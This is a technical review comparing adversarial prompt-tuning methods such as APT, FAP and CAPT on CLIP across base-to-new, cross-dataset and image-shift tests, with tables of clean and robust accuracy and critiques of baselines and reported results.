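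The other 5 points or so could come partly or wholly from changes on the image side rather than from transfer. TeCoA uses a hand-crafted prompt throughout, yet it shows an even wider gap between ImageNet and other datasets, 6 points against 17 in the tests of Cui and colleagues.

These prompts make it hard to say more because changing the prompt also changes the "encoder", so set-up 2 has no exact counterpart here. With APT, an experimenter can hold the encoder fixed and swap one text prompt for another.

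AdvVP is the closest to a control because it keeps the hand-crafted text. It lost 18 points on the unseen datasets, so a large loss doesn't require a learned text prompt. But its image side is designed rather differently from those of the other methods. A better control would tune AdvVLP or FAP on clean images, with everything else unchanged, and compare the results on the same ten datasets.

The choice of baseline can change whether a tuned prompt appears to gain or lose accuracy. In this test, FAP has about 48% clean accuracy and 25% robust accuracy. Compared with original CLIP, which has 4.3% robust accuracy, FAP loses 14 points of clean accuracy and gains 21 points of robust accuracy. Li and colleagues' robust encoder with hand-crafted prompts scored 45.2% clean and 32.1% robust accuracy at the same budget and on the same eleven datasets. FAP is about 3 points better than that encoder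 on clean images and 7 points worse on attacked ones.

Neither comparison measures FAP's transfer loss, because the image side differs in both. The second is also somewhat unfair to FAP, which was trained on about 1% of ImageNet, while Li and colleagues' encoder had already been trained on all of it. The second comparison is still useful for choosing a model to deploy, since the robust encoder with a hand-crafted prompt is a real alternative to FAP.

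### What tuning on clean images already costs

CoOp's 11-point transfer loss on new classes, mentioned earlier, involves no attacked images at all. Zhou and colleagues measured it on original CLIP with the larger ViT-B/16 image encoder, 16 shots and four context vectors that started out as the words "a photo of a". The average hides large differences between datasets. These are the clean accuracies on new classes, in per cent, sorted by CoOp's loss:

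| Dataset | Hand-crafted | CoOp | CoOp's loss (points) | CoCoOp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.14 | 67.88 | 0.26 | 70.43 |
| OxfordPets | 97.26 | 95.29 | 1.97 | 97.69 |
| Caltech101 | 94.00 | 89.81 | 4.19 | 93.81 |
| Food101 | 91.22 | 82.26 | 8.96 | 91.29 |
| EuroSAT | 64.05 | 54.74 | 9.31 | 60.04 |
| SUN397 | 75.35 | 65.89 | 9.46 | 76.86 |
| FGVCAircraft | 36.29 | 22.30 | 13.99 | 23.71 |
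| StanfordCars | 74.89 | 60.40 | 14.49 | 73.59 |
| Flowers102 | 77.80 | 59.67 | 18.13 | 71.75 |
| DTD | 59.90 | 41.18 | 18.72 | 56.00 |
| UCF101 | 77.50 | 56.05 | 21.45 | 73.45 |
| Average | 74.22 | 63.22 | 11.00 | 71.69 |

CoOp lost almost nothing on ImageNet, where its prompt trained on 500 classes. This fits the idea that training on more classes helps a prompt work with new class names. But the number of classes can't be the whole explanation, because CoOp lost only 2 points on the pets dataset, which has fewer than 20 base classes.

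Zhou and colleagues blame the accuracy loss on the fixed context, which CoOp optimises for one particular set of classes. Their method, CoCoOp, adds a vector computed from each image to the context, so the prompt varies with the image. It reduces the average loss to 2.5 points but still does worse than the hand-crafted prompt on seven of the eleven datasets.

The CoCoOp paper also tested whether CoCoOp's advantage came from having more parameters, by giving CoOp 60 context vectors on ImageNet. Accuracy on the new classes fell from 67.88% to 65.34%, while accuracy on the base classes hardly changed. The much longer prompt therefore transferred worse, though this was only one test, on clean images.

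Testing on base and new classes together would have hidden CoOp's loss of accuracy on the new classes, because its gain on the base classes made up for it. When Zhou and colleagues let the model choose among all the classes of a dataset at once, CoOp averaged 65.55% and hand-crafted prompts averaged 65.22%.

The hand-crafted baseline is probably a little too strong for a comparison on unseen tasks. Zhou and colleagues note that CLIP's developers tuned the manual prompt for each dataset using all the classes in the test data. Someone with a new task would have to write a prompt without that help, so results for a plain "a photo of a [class]" are worth reporting alongside those for the dataset-specific prompt.

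The choice of baseline can decide whether a prompt appears to lose accuracy. The APT prompt described earlier lost 3.4 points of clean accuracy on EuroSAT compared with the 20.3% that Li and colleagues list for their robust encoder with hand-engineered prompts. They also list 16.4% for the same encoder in its basic form, and the prompt gained 0.5 points over that figure.

### What attacked training images add

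Li and colleagues compared cleanly and adversarially tuned prompts on the same robust encoder. This is the right comparison for measuring how much accuracy is lost by training on attacked images, but they tested the prompts on the training classes. The effects varied widely across datasets around the averages given earlier. At 4/255 with 16 shots, training on attacked images lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points (Caltech101) to 7.9 points (StanfordCars), and raised robust accuracy by 3.5 points (ImageNet) to 16.8 points (EuroSAT).

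The paper calls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy attractive and cites the flowers dataset, where the tuned prompt lost 2.3 points of clean accuracy and gained 11.2 points of robust accuracy. The gain was larger than the loss on most datasets, but not on those of cars, food and aircraft. On cars, the prompt lost 7.9 points of clean accuracy and gained 4.9 points of robust accuracy.

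Zhang and colleagues' comparison of AdvPT with CoOp, described earlier, also covers only the training classes. In it, AdvPT lost a little clean accuracy, and lost less on the larger of the two models.

FAP provides some indirect evidence for new classes. Its training loss has one term for accuracy on clean images and another, weighted by $\lambda$, that keeps the predictions on clean and attacked images close together. Raising $\lambda$ from 1.0 to 3.5 lowered clean accuracy by about 5 points on the base classes (from 71.95% to 66.49%) and about 11 points on the new classes (from 52.47% to 41.57%).

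This suggests that adversarial training reduces accuracy more on unseen classes than the seen-class comparisons imply. However, the experiment did not include $\lambda=0$, which would be tuning on clean images alone. It also used original CLIP with learned vectors in both encoders, so the extra accuracy loss could come from the vectors in the image encoder.

Another rough estimate suggests, by contrast, that the attacks cause little of the loss. APT prompts on a robust encoder lose about 12 points of clean accuracy on new classes, and CoOp loses 11 on original CLIP. If tuning on clean images lowered accuracy equally on both encoders, the attacks would account for only about one point. That assumption is doubtful because a robust encoder starts from a lower clean accuracy, so 12 points is a larger share of it, and because CoOp's 11 points come from a different model size and a shorter prompt.

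None of the comparisons described here tests a cleanly tuned prompt on new classes with a robust encoder, though someone may have published that test elsewhere. Without it, we can only guess how much accuracy on unseen classes a prompt loses from being trained on attacks, and we can't treat APT's 12 points as a measure of that loss.

The missing run is easy to add to an APT experiment. The experimenter trains a second prompt on the same base-class images without the attack, keeping the encoder, the number of context vectors, their starting values and the number of epochs the same. The experimenter then tests both prompts on the new classes, with a fresh attack against each. The clean run takes much less computation than the adversarial one. The encoder is frozen and the clean images don't change, so the image vectors can be computed once and reused, unless training crops or flips the images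 at random.

Training each prompt once is not enough to detect a small loss of accuracy from adversarial tuning. FAP's clean accuracy on new classes had a standard deviation of about 3.6 points across three random seeds, enough to hide a loss of one or two points. Using the same seeds and the same sample of training images for both prompts would remove part of that variation.

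## Testing on classes left out of training

Chen and colleagues report the most detailed base-to-new results. In their tests, text prompts tuned with APT are clearly less accurate than hand-crafted prompts on new classes, for both clean and attacked images. FAP, which puts learned vectors in both encoders, roughly matches the hand-crafted prompt on average but has lower clean accuracy on most datasets.

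### Running the test

1. Split the classes of a dataset into two halves, base and new. Results are comparable with earlier papers only if the split is the same.
2. Draw 16 training images for each base class and tune the prompt on them, using only the base class names.
3. Test the prompt on fresh images of the base classes, with the base names as the possible answers. Then test it on images of the new classes, with the new names as the possible answers.
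4. Repeat both tests on attacked images, running a new attack against this prompt.
5. Put the hand-crafted prompt through steps 3 and 4 with the same encoder, test images and attack settings.
6. Calculate the clean and robust transfer losses on the new classes.

Without step 5, the results show only the drop from base to new classes, not the transfer loss. The base-class results are still needed to show whether training worked. It also helps to calculate the accuracy of random guessing, which is 0.2% for ImageNet's 500 new classes but about 20% for EuroSAT's five.

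Chen and colleagues ran this test on eleven datasets, using the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP with an image encoder hardened by TeCoA. They attacked it with 100 PGD steps of size ε/4 from a random start. The APT prompts have 16 context vectors. The hand-crafted prompts are tailored to each dataset, such as "a centered satellite photo of [class]" for EuroSAT.

### APT on a robust encoder

The table gives the averages over the eleven datasets at 4/255, as clean/robust accuracy in per cent.

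| Classes | Hand-crafted prompt | APT | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 44.51/14.62 | 58.62/27.40 | +14.11/+12.78 |
| New | 42.16/16.14 | 30.13/10.96 | −12.03/−5.18 |

The transfer loss is 12.0 points of clean accuracy and 5.2 points of robust accuracy. As a share of the hand-crafted prompt's accuracy, APT loses 29% on clean images and 32% on attacked ones. The robust loss is smaller in points because the hand-crafted prompt's robust accuracy was already lower than its clean accuracy.

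Excluding ImageNet, which the encoder was trained on, barely changes the result. On the other ten datasets, APT loses 12.6 points of clean accuracy and 5.6 points of robust accuracy.

One of the base-class figures is probably wrong. Chen and colleagues report that the hand-crafted prompt has 59.49% clean accuracy on the base classes of Food101 at 4/255, compared with 55.18% at 1/255. Food101 is the only dataset where the encoder trained for the larger budget scores higher. The 4/255 figure is also far above the 32.19% they report for the new classes and the 23.52% for all 101 classes together. The published base average includes this figure. If the true value were about the same as for the new classes, the base average would be 42.0%, and APT's clean gain would be 16.6 points instead of 14.1. The transfer loss would not change, since it uses only the new classes.

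A user who knows in advance which half of the classes an image belongs to can avoid the loss by using the tuned prompt for the trained classes and the hand-crafted one for the rest. The loss matters when one prompt has to work for any list of classes.

### Differences between datasets

The results behind the average differ widely across datasets. The next table gives clean/robust accuracy on the new classes at 4/255, sorted by how much clean accuracy APT loses. UCF101, at the top, contains images of human actions.

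| Dataset | Hand-crafted | APT | APT's clean loss (points) | FAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101 | 44.67/9.73 | 25.15/5.90 | 19.5 | 29.15/10.06 |
| Flowers102 | 38.94/10.28 | 19.65/4.75 | 19.3 | 27.73/7.94 |
| EuroSAT | 30.85/22.36 | 11.95/5.33 | 18.9 | 43.26/28.00 |
| SUN397 | 45.36/10.84 | 30.08/6.97 | 15.3 | 41.31/12.42 |
| Caltech101 | 83.08/54.37 | 69.21/42.03 | 13.9 | 70.20/44.87 |
| Food101 | 32.19/5.61 | 18.61/3.79 | 13.6 | 42.72/10.37 |
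| DTD | 34.30/18.48 | 23.67/10.75 | 10.6 | 26.93/15.10 |
| OxfordPets | 82.10/29.25 | 73.04/23.21 | 9.1 | 68.51/26.51 |
| ImageNet | 44.95/13.67 | 38.56/12.47 | 6.4 | 37.43/13.05 |
| FGVCAircraft | 9.96/0.90 | 5.82/2.22 | 4.1 | 15.78/3.90 |
| StanfordCars | 17.38/2.08 | 15.72/3.14 | 1.7 | 34.41/5.64 |

APT loses clean accuracy on all eleven datasets and robust accuracy on nine. On the other two, aircraft and cars, it gains about one point of robust accuracy each, but neither prompt reaches 4%.

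On EuroSAT, APT scores 11.95%, well below the 20% expected from guessing. A prompt that had lost all information about the new classes would score near 20%, so APT's prompt must be steering images towards wrong classes. The hand-crafted prompt also does poorly, at only 11 points above guessing.

EuroSAT also shows how misleading the drop from base to new classes can be. APT falls from 81.76% on the base classes to 11.95% on the new ones, a drop of 70 points. Only 19 of those points are transfer loss. Another 34 are accuracy that tuning gained on the base classes, and the remaining 17 arise because the new classes are harder for the hand-crafted prompt too.

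A tuned prompt can lose clean accuracy on new classes while gaining little on the base classes. On the pets dataset, APT raised clean accuracy by 0.1 points on the base classes and lowered it by 9.1 on the new ones. On ImageNet, it raised base-class accuracy by 0.9 points and lowered new-class accuracy by 6.4. Tuning mainly improved robust accuracy on the base classes, which rose by 7.2 points on pets and 2.4 on ImageNet.

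These results also bear on how much of the loss comes from training on attacks. CoOp, which trains on clean images, lost 11.0 points on original CLIP, almost the same average as APT. But the losses fall on different datasets:

| Dataset | CoOp's clean loss (points) | APT's clean loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.3 | 6.4 |
| OxfordPets | 2.0 | 9.1 |
| Caltech101 | 4.2 | 13.9 |
| FGVCAircraft | 14.0 | 4.1 |
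| StanfordCars | 14.5 | 1.7 |

On aircraft and cars, APT's accuracy could not fall much, because the hand-crafted prompt on the robust encoder scores only 10% and 17%. On the three datasets where the robust encoder still works fairly well, APT loses 6 to 10 points more than CoOp. The similar averages are therefore weak evidence that attacks add little to the accuracy loss. The larger gaps on those three datasets don't prove that attacks add a lot, since the APT prompts are also four times as long and are used with a model of a different size.

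### Other encoders and a smaller budget

APT also loses accuracy on new classes with other encoders and at a different perturbation budget. Chen and colleagues repeated the test at 1/255, on the larger ViT-L/14 image encoder, and on an encoder made more robust with FARE. The table gives average clean/robust accuracy on new classes, excluding ImageNet in the last two rows.

| Encoder | Budget | Hand-crafted | APT | FAP |
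|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, ViT-B/32 | 4/255 | 42.16/16.14 | 30.13/10.96 | 39.77/16.17 |
| TeCoA, ViT-B/32 | 1/255 | 55.57/41.64 | 43.97/31.68 | 56.62/43.34 |
| TeCoA, ViT-L/14 | 4/255 | 54.09/40.04 | 44.68/32.47 | 50.81/38.78 |
| FARE, ViT-B/32 | 4/255 | 51.84/20.95 | 40.20/13.49 | 45.36/22.35 |

APT loses 9 to 12 points of clean accuracy and 5 to 10 points of robust accuracy in every row. At 1/255, it does worse than the hand-crafted prompt on all eleven datasets, on both clean and attacked images. The largest clean losses there are 27 points on flowers and 24 on UCF101, and the smallest are about 4 points, on Caltech101 and ImageNet.

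The loss in robust accuracy is 10.0 points at 1/255 and 5.2 points at 4/255. It is larger under the weaker attack because the hand-crafted prompt has far higher robust accuracy at 1/255. As a share of the hand-crafted prompt's robust accuracy, the loss is 24% at 1/255 and 32% at 4/255.

The averages for ViT-L/14 and FARE may be slightly too low. Elsewhere in the paper, averages labelled as covering ten datasets match the sum of the ten results divided by eleven. If these rows contain the same error, the correct averages and losses would be 1.1 times as large.

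Chen and colleagues also tested OpenCLIP, a separately trained model of the same type as CLIP. APT's clean accuracy was 69.78% on the base classes and 39.11% on the new ones, and its robust accuracy was 35.40% and 13.69%. There is no result for hand-crafted prompts to compare these with, so the 31-point drop in clean accuracy is not clear evidence of transfer loss.

### FAP on a robust encoder

FAP does much better than APT on new classes. At 4/255, it is 2.4 points below the hand-crafted prompt on clean images and level with it on attacked ones. At 1/255, it beats the hand-crafted prompt by 1.1 points on clean images and 1.7 on attacked ones. On the base classes, it gains about as much as APT. These averages alone are not enough to conclude that FAP has solved the problem.

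The individual datasets give a less favourable picture. FAP has lower clean accuracy than the hand-crafted prompt on seven of the eleven datasets at both budgets. The averages look good because of large gains on three datasets:

| Dataset | FAP's clean gain at 4/255 (points) | FAP's clean gain at 1/255 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| StanfordCars | 17.0 | 14.0 |
| EuroSAT | 12.4 | 11.0 |
| Food101 | 10.5 | 10.3 |

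The median is less sensitive to a few large values. FAP's median loss in clean accuracy is 7.4 points at 4/255 and 1.3 points at 1/255. The median difference in robust accuracy is under half a point at both budgets. So on a typical dataset, FAP keeps the hand-crafted prompt's robustness on new classes but loses a fair amount of clean accuracy at the larger budget.

Cars, food and satellite images are also datasets where hardening the encoder with TeCoA lowers clean accuracy a lot. FAP's learned vectors on the image side may recover some of that accuracy across the whole dataset, including the new classes. If so, the average looks good because this gain offsets a loss on the text side.

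One way to separate the two effects would be to keep FAP's learned image vectors but replace its learned text with the hand-crafted text. This would show whether the learned text helps or hurts on new classes, though the control would be imperfect because FAP trains the image vectors and text together.

It is also unclear whether FAP transfers better because of its image-side vectors, its much shorter training or the clean images in its training loss. Chen and colleagues show that a text prompt can come closer to the hand-crafted prompt's accuracy without image-side vectors. Their method, ADAPT, scores 38.98% clean accuracy and 15.65% robust accuracy on new classes at 4/255.

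### FAP and its rivals on ordinary CLIP

*Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models*, which introduced FAP, includes its own base-to-new test. The test uses the same eleven datasets and model size, but starts from ordinary CLIP weights and covers only a perturbation limit of 1/255. Each result is the mean of three runs with different random seeds, and the figure after ± is the standard deviation.

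| Method | Base, clean (%) | Base, robust (%) | New, clean (%) | New, robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvVP | 31.7 ± 6.6 | 14.4 ± 2.3 | 30.4 ± 6.4 | 13.4 ± 2.8 |
| AdvVLP | 59.0 ± 11.7 | 32.4 ± 6.7 | 46.9 ± 7.4 | 21.6 ± 3.9 |
| AdvMaPLe | 60.4 ± 8.0 | 30.7 ± 4.7 | 46.2 ± 6.4 | 20.3 ± 3.4 |
| FAP | 70.5 ± 0.8 | 38.1 ± 2.2 | 49.6 ± 3.6 | 21.9 ± 2.6 |

The table has no row for the hand-crafted prompt. Ordinary CLIP with hand-crafted prompts scores 61.9% on clean images from the full datasets, and it probably scores higher on the new classes alone because it has half as many names to choose from. FAP would then be at least 12 points behind on clean images. An unknown part of that gap comes from changes to the image side, as in the cross-dataset results discussed earlier.

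Each of these standard deviations is the mean of the standard deviations for the eleven datasets, not the standard deviation of their average accuracy. The average accuracy varies less between seeds because high and low results on different datasets partly cancel. If the datasets vary independently, FAP's average clean accuracy on new classes has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, not 3.6. Its clean accuracy on new classes can vary far more on single datasets, with standard deviations of 12.2 points on EuroSAT, 7.7 on DTD and 6.2 on pets.

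The paper also reports two different results for what seem to be the same FAP settings. On new classes, its main table lists 49.58% clean and 21.86% robust accuracy, while its comparison of training objectives lists 51.79% and 23.65%. A gap of about two points between methods is therefore weak evidence that one transfers better.

Chen and colleagues' tables give no standard deviations. If their averages vary about as much as FAP's do here, APT's losses of 12 and 5 points are much too large to be due to chance. FAP's differences from the hand-crafted prompt, which range from −2.4 to +1.7 points, could easily be due to chance.

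Much of the variation comes from runs in which training failed. On the new classes of the pets dataset, AdvVLP averages 57.9% with a standard deviation of 37.0 points. Two runs near 84% and one near 6% would give those figures, and 6% is about what random guessing would score with 18 classes. AdvVP scores exactly 2.00% on the new aircraft classes with every seed. Random guessing would score the same with 50 classes, so the model was probably giving the same answer for every image. AdvVP is also close to chance on both the base and new classes of Food101 and UCF101, so its low average is weak evidence about transfer.

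Failed runs also explain FAP's lead over AdvVLP in average clean accuracy on new classes. AdvVLP scores higher than FAP on seven of the eleven datasets, including Caltech101, where it reaches 84.5% to FAP's 76.5%. FAP is ahead only on pets, flowers, aircraft and textures, the four datasets where AdvVLP's results vary most between runs. FAP's advantage here is therefore that it trains reliably, and there is little evidence that its prompts transfer better once training has succeeded.

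AdvVP keeps the hand-crafted text, so the few datasets where it trained properly allow a useful comparison with FAP, which learns its text prompts. On the new classes of Caltech101, AdvVP is 12 points more accurate than FAP on clean images (88.8% against 76.5%) and nearly as accurate on attacked ones (49.1% against 50.0%). The comparison is less clear on SUN397, where AdvVP is slightly ahead on clean images (62.2% against 61.5%) but well behind on attacked ones (21.1% against 30.8%).

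A method can look much better or worse on new classes depending on whether a paper emphasises clean or robust accuracy. FAP's training loss includes a term that pushes the image vectors of clean and attacked pictures apart, as measured by cosine similarity. Using mean squared error instead raised clean accuracy on new classes from 51.8% to 64.7% but lowered robust accuracy from 23.7% to 15.9%, so neither version transfers better overall.

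FAP scores much higher on new classes when it starts from a robust encoder. With ordinary CLIP, at a budget of 1/255, it scores 49.6% clean and 21.9% robust. With the TeCoA encoder at the same budget, it scores 56.6% and 43.3% in the tests of Chen and colleagues. The training attacks used two steps in one paper and three in the other, but this is unlikely to explain a doubling of robust accuracy. However, the better result takes much more computation and data if the encoder's own training is counted.

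### A doubtful result for APT on ordinary CLIP

*Evolution-based Region Adversarial Prompt Learning for Robustness Enhancement in Vision-Language Models* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports much worse results for APT. The paper proposes a method that trains on more varied attacks and compares it with the methods in FAP's table, repeating those results unchanged and adding rows for APT and AdvPT. On new classes, APT reaches only 13.99% clean accuracy and 3.07% robust accuracy, which looks like a collapse in transfer.

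The 13.99% is not usable as a measure of transfer, because APT also does badly on the base classes, which it was trained on. Its clean accuracy on them is 18.21%, compared with 60.73% in the same paper's test on full datasets with the same number of images per class. On flowers, it gets 86.63% of images right when choosing among all 102 classes, but only 2.07%, about the rate for guessing, when choosing among the base half, which should be easier. Either training failed or the evaluation has an error.

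The AdvPT row is also odd. Jia and colleagues report 26.53% clean accuracy on the base classes of ImageNet and 69.03% on the new ones, so the prompt does far worse on the classes it was trained on. Its average on new classes, 44.94% clean and 8.84% robust, is no safer to cite. Both problems would have been hidden in a table that left out the base-class scores.

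## Testing on other datasets and on changed images

An APT prompt tuned on half of a dataset's classes loses about 12 points of clean accuracy on the other half. A prompt tuned on ImageNet and tested on other datasets loses much less, if anything. Li and colleagues report a small average gain in clean accuracy, while Chen and colleagues, who tuned APT prompts with different settings, found a loss of 1.6 points. Both found a small gain in robust accuracy. On changed images of ImageNet's own classes, prompts with a shared context lose little or nothing on average.

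### Running the two tests

A cross-dataset test goes as follows:

1. Tune the prompt on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, then freeze it.
2. For each of the ten other datasets, put the context vectors in front of that dataset's class names and compute the text vectors, with no further training.
3. Measure accuracy on unaltered test images. Then run a new attack against this prompt, with these class names, and measure accuracy again.
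4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with a hand-crafted prompt on the same encoder, and record its exact wording.
5. Average the losses over the ten datasets, leaving ImageNet out.

Some papers include ImageNet in the average, which matters because the effects are small. The hand-crafted prompts of Li and colleagues average 32.3% clean accuracy over the ten datasets and 33.0% over the eleven with ImageNet. That 0.7-point difference is larger than APT's gain in clean accuracy over the same prompts.

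An image-shift test also starts with a prompt tuned on ImageNet, but it keeps the class names and changes the pictures. These are the usual test sets:

- ImageNet-V2 has new photographs, collected in much the same way as the originals.
- ImageNet-Sketch has sketches of the same classes.
- ImageNet-R has renditions, such as paintings and cartoons, of 200 of the classes.
- ImageNet-A has photographs of 200 classes, chosen because image classifiers get them wrong. The "A" stands for "adversarial", but nobody has altered the images.
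- ObjectNet has household objects photographed from odd angles and against unusual backgrounds.

For the datasets with 200 classes, the experimenter also has to decide whether the model chooses among those 200 names or among all 1,000, which is harder. This choice may be why the hand-crafted prompt scores 21.5% on ImageNet-R in one paper and 37.5% in the other, although its scores on ImageNet itself are nearly the same in both. ImageNet-R scores are therefore safe to compare only within a paper.

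### APT's reported gain on other datasets

Li and colleagues tuned a prompt with a single context vector on 100 images per ImageNet class, using the TeCoA encoder and a budget of 4/255. They report that the prompt raised average accuracy on the ten other datasets by 1.1 points on clean images and 1.7 points on attacked images.

Those gains are relative to a row labelled "TeCoA", which apparently uses one generic template for every dataset. A second row gives results for prompts tailored to each dataset, such as "a centered satellite photo of a [class]". The two rows are identical for Caltech101, cars and scenes, where the tailored prompt is just "a photo of a [class]".

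| Prompt | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Generic template | 31.4 | 10.4 |
| Tailored templates | 32.3 | 10.3 |
| APT | 32.5 | 12.1 |

Against the tailored templates, most of the clean gain disappears. The ten clean accuracies add up to 323.2 for the tailored templates and 325.2 for APT, so the average gain is

$$\frac{325.2-323.2}{10}=0.2\ \text{points}$$

The pets dataset alone contributes 3.7 to that difference of 2.0. Without it, the gain becomes a small loss:

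$$\frac{260.0-261.7}{9}\approx-0.2\ \text{points}$$

So the clean result is best described as no change. The evidence for a robust gain is stronger. APT gains 1.8 points over the tailored templates, or 1.2 without the pets dataset, and it matches or beats them on all ten datasets.

The fair baseline depends on the question. A prompt learned on ImageNet can't include the hint that the pictures come from a satellite, so the generic template is the one to use for testing whether the learned context beats ordinary wording when both are used unchanged across datasets. But someone with satellite images would normally say so in the prompt, so for them the tailored template is the relevant baseline, and it beats APT by 3.4 points on EuroSAT. The tailored template also beats the generic one by 3.9 points on EuroSAT and by 2.6 points on DTD, a dataset of textures. These two datasets account for most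 of the difference between the two hand-crafted baselines.

The wording has much less effect on robust accuracy, as long as it makes sense. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues attacked the robust encoder with six prompts and recorded the worst result for each, averaged over eleven datasets. Three ordinary sentence templates scored between 10.4% and 10.55%, the bare class name scored 10.0%, and a string of random letters before the class name scored 8.5%. Choosing a better ordinary template is therefore unlikely to explain APT's gain of almost 2 points.

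### A rerun that found a loss

Chen and colleagues ran the same kind of test with the same type of encoder and the same budget. They tuned their APT prompt, which had 16 context vectors, on 16 images per class. Average clean accuracy fell from 33.03% to 31.45%, while robust accuracy rose from 10.85% to 11.70%. In the table of clean accuracies, the first three columns of figures come from Li and colleagues, with their tailored templates as the baseline, and the last three come from Chen and colleagues.

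| Dataset | Hand-crafted | APT, 1 vector, 100 shots | Change | Hand-crafted | APT, 16 vectors, 16 shots | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OxfordPets | 61.5 | 65.2 | +3.7 | 66.26 | 64.19 | −2.07 |
| Food101 | 21.7 | 23.9 | +2.2 | 23.52 | 23.77 | +0.25 |
| StanfordCars | 10.3 | 12.1 | +1.8 | 10.32 | 11.21 | +0.89 |
| Caltech101 | 77.4 | 78.3 | +0.9 | 78.78 | 77.40 | −1.38 |
| SUN397 | 32.0 | 32.8 | +0.8 | 33.24 | 31.85 | −1.39 |
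| FGVCAircraft | 7.0 | 7.1 | +0.1 | 7.17 | 4.17 | −3.00 |
| UCF101 | 36.2 | 35.5 | −0.7 | 36.98 | 33.73 | −3.25 |
| Flowers102 | 30.5 | 29.1 | −1.4 | 30.13 | 27.65 | −2.48 |
| DTD | 26.3 | 24.3 | −2.0 | 24.29 | 23.52 | −0.77 |
| EuroSAT | 20.3 | 16.9 | −3.4 | 19.56 | 16.98 | −2.58 |
| Average | 32.3 | 32.5 | +0.2 | 33.03 | 31.45 | −1.58 |

The two average changes differ by about 1.8 points. Roughly 0.7 points come from the baseline hand-crafted prompts, which score higher in the second paper, and the other 1.1 come from the tuned prompt, which scores lower there.

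Most of the difference between the baselines comes from the pets dataset, where the hand-crafted prompt scores 4.8 points higher in the second paper. The only visible difference between the templates printed in the two papers for this dataset, "a photo of a [class], a type of pet", is a full stop at the end. Punctuation does change the text vectors, but I would not assume it explains 4.8 points. The encoder weights or the image processing may also differ.

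Whatever its cause, the gap between the two baselines undermines the average gain that Li and colleagues found, because that gain depends on the pets dataset. Their tuned prompt reached 65.2% on it, which is above their own baseline but a point below Chen and colleagues' baseline. Chen and colleagues' baseline is also more than a point higher on Caltech101 and SUN397, where the printed templates again differ only by a full stop.

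The two tuned prompts differ in context length and shots, and both differences should favour the prompt from Li and colleagues. They fitted 512 adjustable numbers to 100,000 images, or about 195 images per number. Chen and colleagues fitted 8,192 numbers to 16,000 images, or about two per number, and trained for 50 epochs rather than 20, so they used each image more often.

The ImageNet results fit this explanation. The 16-vector prompt gained about 1 point of clean accuracy on the classes it was trained on, compared with 0.4 points for the single vector, but it did worse elsewhere.

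Neither paper varies one setting at a time in this test, so the effects of prompt length, shots and epochs can't be separated. Four runs would separate the effects of length and shots by testing one and 16 vectors, each with 16 and 100 shots, while keeping the templates, encoder and number of updates the same. Each run would need several random seeds, because neither paper reports how much its averages vary between seeds. The computing time is manageable, since Chen and colleagues tuned an APT prompt on half of ImageNet's classes with 16 shots in 5.8 hours on a Quadro RTX 8000 graphics card.

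The two papers report largely similar results for robust accuracy. Both find an average gain, with the largest gain on pets (7.6 and 4.9 points). Without pets, the average gain in the second paper falls from 0.9 to 0.4 points, which is too small to rely on.

### Prompts in both encoders

FAP, which puts learned vectors in both encoders, did much better than APT on new classes, but the two perform almost equally in Chen and colleagues' cross-dataset test. FAP averages 31.5% clean accuracy and 11.9% robust accuracy, which is 1.5 points lower than the hand-crafted prompt on clean images and 1.1 points higher on attacked ones.

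The change is clearest on the datasets that had raised FAP's average in the base-to-new test. FAP gained 17 points of clean accuracy on unseen car models when tuned on the other half of the models, but loses 0.7 points on cars when tuned on ImageNet. On satellite images, a gain of 12 points becomes a loss of 2.8. This supports the idea that FAP's earlier gains came from adapting the image side to one kind of picture, which helped on all classes of that dataset, trained or not. Tuning on ImageNet can't adapt the image side specifically to cars or satellite images.

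Other cross-dataset results, including those in the paper that introduced FAP, use original CLIP as the baseline. Jia and colleagues also tune on 16 ImageNet images per class, and they describe clean accuracy on the other datasets as slightly lower than original CLIP's. A comparison with original CLIP can't isolate the effect of the learned text.

*Revisiting the Robust Generalization of Adversarial Prompt Tuning* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger gain. Its method, CAPT, also learns vectors in both encoders. The training loss combines accuracy on clean images with two terms for attacked images. One term pulls the predictions on attacked images towards the tuned model's predictions on clean images, and the other pulls them towards those of a frozen CLIP. CAPT was tuned on 100 images per ImageNet class at 4/255 and compared with Li and colleagues' results for hand-crafted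 prompts. It raises average clean accuracy on the ten other datasets from 32.3% to 48.7% and robust accuracy from 10.3% to 19.7%.

I'd treat these figures with caution, because the ImageNet result is hard to believe for the encoder described. Yang and colleagues state that all the methods use the same frozen encoders, with TeCoA weights for the image encoder. Yet CAPT reaches 65.7% clean accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 39.9% for the hand-crafted prompt. Even original CLIP, which has lost no accuracy to hardening, scores 62.1% with a hand-crafted prompt. FAP, which has a similar design to CAPT, reaches only 40.3% on ImageNet in Chen and colleagues' tests with a TeCoA encoder.

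The link to the frozen CLIP does not explain the jump, since a version without that term scores 66.2%. CAPT and the baselines may have used different encoder weights, in which case the gain on other datasets would combine the effects of the encoder and the prompt. Running the hand-crafted prompt on the exact weights that CAPT used would show whether this is the case.

Despite these high averages, CAPT does badly on EuroSAT. Clean accuracy falls from 20.3% to 13.2%, close to the 10% expected from guessing, and robust accuracy falls from 9.2% to 2.0%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the large difference between satellite images and ImageNet.

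### The same classes in changed images

For the image-shift test, Li and colleagues used four context vectors and 16 shots at 4/255. The table gives clean/robust accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Hand-crafted prompt | APT, shared context | APT, class-specific context | Linear layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 39.86/10.28 | 40.80/12.33 | 37.18/9.49 | 31.92/12.90 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 32.74/7.49 | 33.20/9.04 | 28.93/6.65 | 25.55/9.52 |
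| ImageNet-Sketch | 17.40/7.21 | 18.35/8.04 | 12.72/4.83 | 10.02/5.05 |
| ImageNet-R | 21.46/5.80 | 22.66/6.97 | 15.06/3.57 | 13.34/4.55 |
| ObjectNet | 9.16/1.15 | 9.31/1.49 | 7.17/0.61 | 5.57/0.86 |

The shared context slightly outperforms the hand-crafted prompt on all four shifted datasets, by an average of 0.7 points on clean images and 1.0 on attacked ones.

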